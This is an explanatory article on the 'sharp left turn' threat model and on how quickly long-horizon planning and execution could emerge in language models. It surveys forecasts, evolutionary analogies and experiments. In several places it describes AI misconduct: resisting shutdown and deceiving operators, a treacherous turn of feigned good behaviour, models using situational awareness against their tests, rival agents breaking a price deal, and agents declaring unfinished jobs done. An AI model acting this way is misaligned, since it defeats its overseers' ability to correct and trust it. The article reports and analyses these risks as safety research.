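# Sharp left turns and smooth fast transitions: how quickly planning and execution could emerge in language models

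## What are a sharp left turn and a smooth fast transition?

A sharp left turn is a hypothetical rapid rise in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's general capability during which the methods that kept the system aligned stop working. A system is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term "sharp left turn" in 2022. In a smooth fast transition, the ability to plan and carry out long projects rises continuously, but the whole rise takes only weeks or months.

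Both ideas are relevant to language models because these systems could answer exam questions and write short programs well before they could carry out a project lasting days. Several writers suspect that the ability to carry out long projects could develop quickly once it begins to emerge. They disagree about whether it would come as a jump, how long it would take and whether existing safety methods would keep working.

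### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the connections slightly so that it predicts the text better. Each adjustment is called a training step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of information but has no consistent way of acting.

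Post-training shapes how the model acts. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. The reward may come from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers repeatedly train and test the model until they are satisfied with the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A sudden change in planning ability therefore need not happen during pretraining.

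During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model that they can test or go back to. They then connect the model to tools and supporting software, known as scaffolding, that let it search the web, keep notes and act over many steps. A model set up this way to pursue goals is called an agent. A company can use its new system internally before releasing it, and outsiders usually know little about that period. They see a few releases a year but not the checkpoints in between.

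### Answering a question about a shop, and running one

Short-horizon skill is the ability to do tasks that take one answer or a few steps, such as finding a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk. Running the shop that sells the milk also requires planning and execution. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a distant goal. Execution is carrying out the plan over many steps without losing track, which includes noticing and fixing errors.

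In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested a language model's planning and execution in *Project Vend*, a trial with the evaluation company Andon Labs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. When an employee asked for Chocomel, the Dutch chocolate milk, the model quickly found two suppliers. It was worse at anticipating what a sale might lead to. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind.

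The model's handling of discounts shows the failure of execution most clearly. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Both the reply and the plan were sensible, but within days the model was offering codes again, and the shop lost money.

Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to thin scaffolding around the model. The shop's full history was also too long for the model to process at once, so it had to rely on notes. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models had better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although the agents still needed a great deal of human support. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, we can't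 tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from better planning or execution inside the model.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that an agent manages a vending business for a simulated year, and the score is an average over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a competitive variant in which three recent models ran rival machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. It may have done so deliberately or lost track of its own proposal, and we couldn't tell which from the sales figures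 alone.

Researchers have more general measures of the same gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The doubling time is the calendar time in which that horizon doubles. Within a task, step accuracy is the probability that the model gets a single step right, and the hazard rate is the chance that it fails fatally in the next unit of the task, given success so far.

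### Soares's term and the three claims

Soares expected that a team would eventually build a system able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, largely without training aimed at its most impressive feats. His central claim was that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that the system's competence would carry over to situations its training did not cover, but its willingness to let people shut it down would not. He argued for this mainly by analogy with human evolution and left the mechanism and timing open.

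Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, found the argument worrying but vague. In the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, she recalled that members of her team had each interpreted it differently. She and three co-authors therefore reduced it to three claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022; Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum).

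1. **Capabilities generalise far.** Some AI system performs impressively and also does well in many domains for which nobody trained or tuned it. The argument needs this claim because no developer is going to train a system directly for the task of disempowering humanity. A system that could do so would have to get there with abilities it learned for other purposes.
2. **Alignment methods that used to work fail during the change.** They suited earlier versions of the technology. The new version draws its ability from something new, or has reached a level that calls for a different kind of method.
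3. **Humans cannot intervene.** People may fail to notice the change, because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention. They may also notice it and still be unable to make enough progress on alignment in time.

The group added two optional sub-claims to the first claim, each of which makes the scenario more dangerous. One is that capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time. The other is that they do so in a discrete jump, which the group called a phase transition, rather than continuously. Such a jump could come from a capability overhang, which is a set of abilities that a model already has but cannot use until it gains one missing ability or input.

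The threat model therefore does not depend on a discrete jump, though it can include one. This is easy to miss, partly because Krakovna described the first claim more loosely in the interview, as a rapid phase transition. In a follow-up post, the four co-authors defined a sharp left turn as a possible rapid increase in capabilities "such as planning and world modeling". A world model is an internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. "Rapid" here does not mean discontinuous. The short definition in the *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, does not mention speed. It requires only that, as an AI trains, its capabilities generalise across many domains while its earlier alignment properties do not.

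Showing that abilities grow smoothly therefore refutes only an optional sub-claim and doesn't address the other three claims. The threat model needs all three, so good evidence against any one of them would be enough to reject it. For example, if alignment methods kept working throughout, even a very sudden gain in planning would not be a sharp left turn.

### The shape of the curve and the time on the calendar

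CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the continuity of AI progress from its speed, two questions that are often merged. Progress is continuous if an observer could have predicted it from earlier trends. Nuclear weapons broke the previous trend in explosive power, while computer processors improved more continuously. Speed is how much calendar time the change takes. Progress can therefore be fast and continuous, or slow overall with sudden jumps.

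Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, and a model's score on a test of long projects stays at 10% for most of it. Then the score climbs to 90% within 1% of the run, or 21 hours and 36 minutes. Researchers use the term "abrupt learning" for a long plateau followed by a fast improvement within a small part of training.

Whether the climb looks like a jump depends on how often anyone measures it. Suppose also that the run has 500,000 equal training steps of about 16 seconds each, and that the score rises at an even rate. The climb then takes 5,000 steps.

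| How often developers test the model | Tests during the climb | Rise from one test to the next |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 5,000 | 0.016 percentage points |
| Every 1,000 steps (about 4.3 hours) | 5 | 16 percentage points |
| Once a week | 0 or 1 | up to 80 percentage points |

The curve is smooth from one step to the next, but a team that tests a checkpoint once a week sees one model that cannot handle long projects and then one that can. The public, which sees only the released model, cannot tell whether the improvement took a day or the whole 90 days. The figures are invented, but they show that a smooth change can still leave developers less than a day to react. If a thorough safety evaluation takes a week, the climb ends long before the first results come in.

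A smooth fast transition would usually take longer than a sharp left turn, spanning several training runs or releases over weeks or months. Each version would be somewhat better than the last at planning and at recovering from its errors, but no single comparison between versions would necessarily look alarming. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2023) compares this to the face of Mount Everest. The face is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it.

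Writers who agree that progress will be continuous still disagree about how long it will take. The same essay gives researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper suggested it could happen faster. Once a laboratory has AI that can fully replace its staff, it could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and if those AIs did AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Both estimates concern a much wider change than the emergence of planning and execution in a language model, but they show that continuity does not determine how long a change takes.

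The words "slow" and "fast" don't help much in comparing such forecasts, because writers use them differently. CeSIA calls a change over months or years "slow" and one over days or even hours "fast", so a six-week transition falls somewhere between the two. But the essayist who compared the years in Davidson's forecast to Everest considers them fast. It is safer to compare how long each writer expects the transition to take and which ability it involves.

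### Treacherous turns and self-improvement

Many people confuse a sharp left turn with a treacherous turn, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because the names are similar. A system that makes a treacherous turn behaves well as a strategy until it can behave badly without being stopped. Neither its abilities nor its aims need to change when it drops the strategy. A sharp left turn is a change in capability and requires no pretence beforehand. The system may have behaved well earlier simply because its training had covered the situations it met.

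Evidence of a sharp left turn would be a large difference in capability between checkpoints from before and after it, while evidence of a treacherous turn could be a difference in behavior between two identical copies of a model, one supervised and the other not. A sharp left turn could still lead to a treacherous turn, since Soares expects a system that has gone through a sharp left turn to resist being shut down and to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

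Recursive self-improvement is a different idea, in which an AI system improves its own design and then uses the improved design to make further improvements. Soares accepts that this is one way to take a sharp left turn, but says he has in mind something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". He points out that humans outstrip the other animals without the understanding or control of their own minds that recursive self-improvement would require. On his view, a sharp left turn could happen in an ordinary training run, where the developers' own procedure makes every adjustment and the model does no AI research.

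## Why might planning and execution come late and then arrive quickly?

Language models may already have most of the abilities a long project requires and still be unable to finish one, because they lack one or two abilities that the rest depend on. If so, their performance on long projects would look poor for years and then improve very quickly. This capability overhang argument has three premises.

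1. Learning to predict text teaches a model a great deal about how the world works over long periods.
2. Models fail at long projects because one or a few abilities are missing, such as memory, persistence or error correction.
3. Once a model gains the missing ability, it can put everything else it has learned to use at once.

The argument depends on all three. A model could know a lot about long projects and still need slow training in ten separate abilities before it could complete a long project.

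### What a text predictor learns about long projects

In pretraining, the model only has to predict the next piece of text, and it gets feedback immediately. But that text may come from the history of a ten-year building project. A model will predict that history better if it has learned that permits come before foundations and that builders run late.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that AI would not take over by out-planning humanity. A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, disagreed in a long reply under their post. He wrote that language models already understood quite a lot about how events unfold over long periods, although they were trained to predict the next word, and could reasonably judge the long-run effects of an action. He therefore expected that smart systems could "be quickly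 fine-tuned to pursue long-horizon goals". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples.

His claim is narrower than the overhang argument. He accepted that short-horizon training leaves models worse at complex skills whose results show only after a long time. But he argued that a model could start aiming at distant goals with the judgement it already had, and he didn't think such a model needed superhuman skill at long tasks to be a concern.

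He also suspected that most planning consists of short pieces of thinking about distant events. For example, a shopkeeper can decide in a few minutes what to order for next month. He was less sure about forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which may take long stretches of work that nobody can break into short pieces. If he's right about ordinary planning, short-horizon skill already covers much of it, and what remains is mostly execution.

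Many people think the cost of training grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, which would make long-horizon ability expensive and slow to acquire. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds the empirical evidence for this inconclusive. Developers can also save a great deal by starting from a model trained on other tasks or by working up from easy tasks to hard ones, so a proportional estimate is likely to overstate the cost.

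### What is missing

According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, agents typically fail by losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done or drifting away from the goal. Anthropic's shopkeeping model, for example, lost track of an earlier decision about its discount codes. Weston (2025), in *Longer-Horizon Task Training*, names three causes: poor handling of memory, weak feedback when the only reward comes at the end, and failure to carry skills over to new tasks and settings.

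The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, had any effect outside the run. A task is long in the relevant sense if its outcome depends on remembering what has happened, respecting dependencies between its parts, or recovering from mistakes.

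A gap in one ability could hide a model's strength in others. Suppose a project succeeds only if the model remembers what it needs, keeps going and repairs its errors, and suppose these are independent. If their chances are 10%, 90% and 90%, the project succeeds 8.1% of the time. If the chance for memory alone rises to 90%, the success rate rises to 72.9%.

Now suppose that memory and error correction both start at 10%. The project succeeds 0.9% of the time. Fixing memory raises that to only 8.1%, but then fixing error correction raises it to 72.9%. An observer who saw how little the first fix helped could easily conclude that the second wouldn't help much either.

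But the calculation doesn't show how quickly the success rate rises. If memory takes three years to improve from 10% to 90%, the success rate also takes three years to rise. An overhang makes the gain larger, but the gain is sudden only if the missing ability arrives suddenly.

### How the missing ability could arrive

In their post on the sharp left turn, Krakovna and her co-authors start with the general case of one bottleneck skill, then describe more specific ways a system could change quickly.

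A system gains **situational awareness** when it learns that it is an AI and how its developers train and deploy it. It can then use these facts in its plans. For example, a model that has already learned how companies test software could apply that knowledge to its own tests.

If developers give a model memory, its stored knowledge could grow until it reaches a critical point. Alignment methods could appear to work before that point and fail after it. Attempts to restrict memory might also fail, because the model's outputs go out into the world and return in later inputs.

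Some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a field, might make the model's thinking more efficient. The same amount of computation would then produce a week's worth of thought instead of a day's.

A few worked examples in a prompt can get a model to do something it seemed unable to do, by bringing out an ability it already had after pretraining. This change involves no training, so an alignment method that works by adjusting the model's weights has no chance to act on it.

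These mechanisms could work at very different speeds. An engineer can attach a memory store in an afternoon, and a prompt takes effect immediately. Situational awareness and error correction would probably develop over many training steps, so they could still come gradually. The fastest mechanisms are also the easiest to try on purpose, and developers have already tried them. Anthropic's shop trial improved after such changes, but the agents did not become independent.

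The knowledge and the missing part could also be in different systems. Larks (2024), in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, observed that language models were becoming good at planning and forecasting without having goals of their own. People worried about AI had once expected weak goal-seeking agents to come first and improve slowly, which would give the world some practice with them. Larks pointed out that a new goal-seeking agent could consult existing language models for its forecasts and plans, which would make it much more effective from the start than it would be on its own.

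Larks therefore raised the uncomfortable possibility that researchers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the tools are still weak. One reader preferred to ban goal-maximising agents and make do with language models in scaffolding, and cited the lack of human clones as evidence that society can hold back a technology. In practice, developers have turned the language models themselves into agents, so knowledge and agency have improved together in the same products and the gap that Larks feared is smaller.

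### Lengthening a task and changing nothing else

Experiments can test the second and third premises on a small scale. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built sets of tasks with identical rules and the same kind of reasoning, and varied only the number of actions needed to finish. Their tests covered Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

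Extra length alone made training severely unstable. Reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, and an agent that must get a long series of moves right rarely succeeds. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports that successes also become scarce in Sudoku as the minimum number of moves rises from 5 to 15. Any reward comes at the end, so it does not show which moves earned it. A single mistake can also cause training to penalise dozens of correct moves. Long tasks are therefore hard to learn from even when each step is easy, which helps to explain why execution came late.

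Kim and colleagues got around the problem by shortening the tasks, either by letting the agent bundle several moves into one action or by splitting the goal into subgoals. Training became more stable, performance improved, and the models also did better on longer versions of the tasks without further training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an unofficial summary of the study, reports that the Sudoku training puzzles had 20 to 30 empty cells and the longer test puzzles had 45. It also reports that the skill did not carry over to puzzles that required an unfamiliar solving technique.

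The transfer to longer tasks is good evidence that a model can execute tasks longer than those it was trained on. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a large part of planning is dividing a goal into subgoals, and in one of the two methods the researchers did this for the model.

Shortening the horizon can also remove what makes a long task difficult. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies systems that learn from stored records of past behavior. It gives examples in which shortening the horizon destroys information that no amount of data or model capacity can recover. This can happen when a choice has consequences beyond the shortened period. For example, if a system learns from one week at a time, a discount that raises the week's sales registers as a success even if it ruins the year's accounts.

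### Whether single steps combine into plans

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has learned individual steps can chain them together. They trained small models from scratch on invented recipes, so they knew everything the models had seen. In one domain, Fantasy Alchemy, a Mithril Nugget and Sylph Thread make a Nymph Gel, which goes into a Ruby Matrix, and so on up to the requested item. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more.

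The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training examples | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.12% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.75% | 51.88% | 1.25% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.25% | 47.29% | 11.46% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.54% | 90.00% | 78.54% |

The model that had seen only short tasks knew the individual steps but could hardly ever combine more than five of them. A few middle-length examples then raised its success rate on middle-length tasks from almost zero to about 50%. This fits the overhang argument, which predicts that a single missing ability can keep a model from using skills it already has.

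The long tasks fit the argument less well. Men and colleagues compare 0.00% with 11.46%, but the second model had also trained on all the middle-length examples, and those alone gave 2.71%. The first 5% of the long examples therefore added less than nine percentage points, while half of them added about 76. With 5% of the long examples, the average success rate on middle-length tasks was only 41.59%, compared with 87.66% without any. That drop is hard to explain if the long examples simply supplied a missing ability.

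These examples were also part of the pretraining data, so the results show that a model can learn to combine steps from a few demonstrations, not that a finished model had the ability all along. Another experiment by Men and colleagues comes closer to showing the latter. They took a model pretrained on an equal mix of good and poor ways of working and trained it further on short alchemy tasks, with a teacher model correcting its output piece by piece. Its average success rate rose from 9.32% to 34.71% on middle tasks and from 0.94% to 11.85% on long ones. It also improved in livestock farming and electronic assembly, which the further training had not covered. Pretraining had apparently taught the model good planning habits that it seldom used, and practice on short tasks led it to use them more.

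When poor ways of working outnumbered good ones by two to one, the starting model never completed a long task. Reinforcement learning on long tasks that rewarded only the final result left the success rate at zero, but the teacher's detailed corrections produced some improvement. Developers may therefore need more than a simple reward to bring out an ability that a model almost never displays.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports weaker transfer to longer tasks. A small language model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Its earlier mistakes cannot explain the whole failure, because even when the researchers supplied a correct history up to each point, the model chose the right next action only 68.8% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on 16-step tasks. The longer tasks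 also gave the model more to keep track of, which may be why it did worse than the Sudoku agents of Kim and colleagues. Training directly on the longer tasks improved the results.

### One new ability and its uneven effects

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) measured a missing ability more directly by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem. For example, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the length of a letter. Their starting model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06%.

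Motwani and colleagues attributed the shortfall to a separate skill of tracking and reusing intermediate results. They wrote the chance that the model is still correct after step *j* as

*s*<sub>j</sub> = *p* × *σ*<sub>j</sub> × *s*<sub>j−1</sub>

where *p* is step accuracy and *σ*<sub>j</sub> is the model's reliability in handling a chain of that depth. With their figures, *σ*<sub>2</sub> comes to about 0.51. They then trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Step accuracy rose only to 85.97%, but the model now solved 58.51% of two-problem chains, which puts *σ*<sub>2</sub> at about 0.79. The improvement in step accuracy alone would have taken it to about 38%. Most of the gain therefore came from the chain-handling skill, as the second premise requires.

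The results supported the third premise less well. The model improved on some very different tests, rising from 22.90% to 47.10% in propositional logic and from 5.10% to 10.52% on a difficult mathematics competition. But it rose only from 35.00% to 37.90% on a test of understanding long documents, and fell from 3.70% to 2.60% in geometry. It still solved only 9.82% of chains of five problems, up from 3.57%. The new skill was useful well outside the training tasks, but it clearly didn't put everything else to use at once.

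The two research groups disagree about whether such training creates an ability or reveals one. Motwani and colleagues say it creates one, because their trained model beat the original even when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Men and colleagues object that repeated attempts are a poor test for long tasks, since a model may be able to produce a correct sequence but do so too rarely for anyone to see it. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, for example, has only about a 1.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. The disagreement matters because an ability the model already has could appear as soon as someone finds the right method, while a new one has to be learned. But learning can also be quick, as Motwani and colleagues used five stages of 200 training steps.

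Persistence is another candidate for the missing ability, but too much of it can be harmful, so an agent also has to learn when to stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use a computer's command line from shorter or longer records of work. The agent trained on the longest records was the most persistent in recovering from setbacks, but it solved one text-editing task in only three of eight attempts and took 23.1 rounds on average. An agent trained on records half as long solved the same task in five of eight attempts and took 13.0 rounds. On another task, the more persistent agent often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it.

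### Absent, or not yet brought out?

In 2025, two commenters on *A Bear Case*, an essay predicting limited AI progress, argued over whether language models had any hidden capacity for agency. The sceptic thought the models would have shown it already. Asking early models to think step by step had improved their scores almost immediately, a sign of the reasoning ability that later training developed. Nobody had found a similar prompt that made a model pursue a goal. The sceptic also expected that if agency came with scale, it would have appeared by GPT-4. Instead, the sceptic saw later models as more polished versions of GPT-3.5, but gave about a 20% chance that developers just hadn't found the right training method yet.

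The other commenter replied that step-by-step prompts hadn't brought out long reasoning either. Prompted models did not keep improving as they reasoned for longer, and convincing long reasoning came only after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers could then bring it out of other models with just 1,000 worked examples. Agency might be similar. It might appear without special training only in some much larger future model, and we would then learn that 1,000 examples would have been enough to bring it out of a smaller one. On this view, failing to bring out an ability is only weak evidence that a model lacks it.

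The reply is hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the right method hasn't been found yet. But it predicts that modest training aimed at long tasks should produce large gains, and later work gives that prediction some support. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained first on long worked examples cut into pieces, and then by reinforcement learning with increasingly long time limits. The agent substantially outperformed strong competitors on extremely long tasks and improved on other coding tasks. By 2026, models could also run a simulated vending business for a year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models would not acquire agency.

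The sceptic's observation about prompts may still be correct, because these agents had post-training and scaffolding. Their progress also doesn't show that the ability was already in the base model. *KLong* required specially built training data and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, which looks more like teaching than a single unlocking step. Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep doing this work, and each improvement reduces any overhang. A large jump would now require an ability that developers have overlooked or have tried and failed to train. Such an ability may exist, given the failures that *The Horizon Gap* listed in August 2026.

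## Does human evolution show that such a jump is likely?

Soares expects a jump largely because he thinks one has already happened. He points out that humans broke sharply from earlier trends among animals. They use machines to fly faster and higher than any other species and to carry far heavier loads. Natural selection did not prepare them for any of this, and people reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

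Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same argument. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said that selection had shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans. The same kind of brain later mastered the physics, chemistry and metallurgy behind a nuclear plant. If AI training works similarly, a model could become good at long projects without much training on them.

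### A common core of useful thinking

Selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans overtook chimpanzees in a huge number of fields within a short evolutionary time. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to a mind must improve its thinking in many fields at once. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core and is not a collection of unrelated skills. A training process that found this core would improve a model's planning and execution along with its other skills.

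Soares compares the core to the bottom of an "attractor well", a basin in which a ball rolls to the same place wherever it is released. Training on chess, programming or customer service should push a system towards accurate beliefs and effective choices, because these help in all three. He compares them to the laws of arithmetic, which hold whatever people are counting. He sees no similar pull towards the developers' goals, so he expects alignment to fail when capability rises.

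The basin is a reason to expect general ability eventually, but not necessarily quickly, because its sides could be gentle. An argument for a sudden change also needs something like a threshold.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a nuclear reaction to explain thresholds. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to slightly more. A little extra uranium can turn the first case into the second, though the physics is the same in both. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and grew little by little, but the gap in achievement became enormous. The page also says that nobody knows which change mattered most in humans, or how far AI is from a similar threshold.

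Christiano gave a reason to expect smoother progress in AI. Chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or culture, so simple changes that would have helped with all three could go unused for a very long time. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument. AI developers, by contrast, test their systems for useful work and have a strong incentive to adopt an improvement while it is still small.

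Yudkowsky accepted that the curve of progress should look at least somewhat different when people are trying to build general systems, but he denied that this makes smooth progress the natural assumption. He thought human evolution shows that a small change can bring many abilities at once, regardless of what selection was favouring at the time.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo thought it unlikely that the human mind's underlying algorithms had changed in a major way, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lines separated fairly recently. Yudkowsky reads the same similarity as evidence that small changes can have huge effects. If Ngo is right, much of the gap between human and chimpanzee abilities must have another source, and culture is the obvious candidate.

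### Pope's bottleneck

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. He attributed the human jump to culture, and thought that AI training has no equivalent cause.

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, and they do so much faster than their species evolves. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Over the same generation, evolution makes one small adjustment to the species' genes.
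2. Death wipes out nearly everything an animal has learned. Its offspring inherit its genes and have to start learning again.
3. Humans began to pass on part of their learning through culture. Pope estimated that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.
4. The sudden rise therefore came from the removal of a bottleneck. Individual brains did not have to become much better at learning.
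5. AI training never had this bottleneck. Gradient descent, the procedure that makes the small adjustments during training, changes the model directly, and the model keeps the result.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which loses earlier learning somewhat as a generation's death does. But Pope observed that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so reusing the old training would save relatively little. He saw no untapped gain in AI comparable to the billions of learning steps lost in human evolution as each generation died.

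He concluded that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He compared evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, a problem other carmakers can avoid by not using landmines.

Pope still thought AI systems could improve quickly by taking over AI research or by seeking out new training data that gives them useful abilities. For example, an AI might get better at bioengineering by gathering and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists do. Pope expected both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. He also thought researchers could study them in advance, since early forms of both already existed.

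Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that both routes closely resemble culture. People work out how to train other people and create material to teach their children. If that was enough for a sharp left turn in humans, it might be enough when AI systems do the same for one another. He thought a takeoff lasting a few years would still be sharp, since industrial civilisation took centuries and agricultural civilisation millennia.

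The history in Pope's third step is also less certain than his argument needs. Many young animals learn by imitating their parents, so some knowledge passed between generations even before humans. Humans may have begun to pass on more because something else, such as language or fire, had made knowledge more valuable. In that case the bottleneck only partly explains the jump, and we can't be sure that AI has nothing like the other causes.

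### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach us much about it. But he argues that Pope explained only one of the three ingredients of human progress.

1. **Generation.** People produce ideas and transmit them to others.
2. **Selection.** They keep the ideas that seem true or useful and drop the rest.
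3. **Open-ended accumulation.** They build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no fixed end point.

Language models already take in and produce ideas on a vast scale, so, as Pope said, they resemble humans more than other animals on the first ingredient. That ingredient alone can produce a lot of rubbish, such as the misleading AI-generated images in search results that Byrnes gives as an example. But he thinks AI systems with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

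Byrnes calls the complete process autonomous learning. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. DeepMind's program AlphaZero improved at chess in a similar way, by playing against itself. The rules of chess determined who had won each game, so the program always had a reliable way to select its better moves.

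Mathematics now has a reliable test as well, because the software Lean can check whether every step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Nothing comparable exists for law, military strategy or running a business. People in these fields get some evidence from results, but they also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. This sense can improve with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

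Discernment also affects Pope's second route. Byrnes doesn't think outsiders could estimate an AI's progress by counting its laboratory experiments and training runs, as they could if new data were the main limit. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, because they choose better experiments and understand the results better. Often the data already exists in papers, but nobody has analysed it well. An AI with good judgement might therefore make a lot of progress before it needed a laboratory.

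### A change that needs no new brain

Autonomous learning is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement. To separate them, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone. When she returns in 2025, they have science, nuclear weapons and video games, although their brains are much the same as before. They got there by learning and building on what earlier people had learned. An AI system's abilities could likewise change enormously while its basic design stayed the same.

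Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the move from no open-ended autonomous learning to some, however long that takes. A better training method could bring all three ingredients together in one run, and the system might then keep improving until the run ended. But he would bet on a more gradual transition, lasting perhaps a couple of years. The ingredients can also improve unevenly. A system might judge proofs well and business plans badly, or remember its work for a day but not for a year.

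In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a much sharper change from a different kind of AI that would replace language models. He thinks this approach might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, even without recursive self-improvement. He acknowledges that this forecast is unusual, and it is weak evidence of how quickly language models could learn to plan.

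### AI-produced mathematics in 2026

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not combine the three ingredients to any significant degree. He also noted that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, though he joked that this might have changed since he last checked the news.

In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI said the model needed 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

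Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but controversial. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reports both rumours about where the proof came from and OpenAI's denial of the allegations. The dispute matters here because Byrnes asks how much a system can do by itself.

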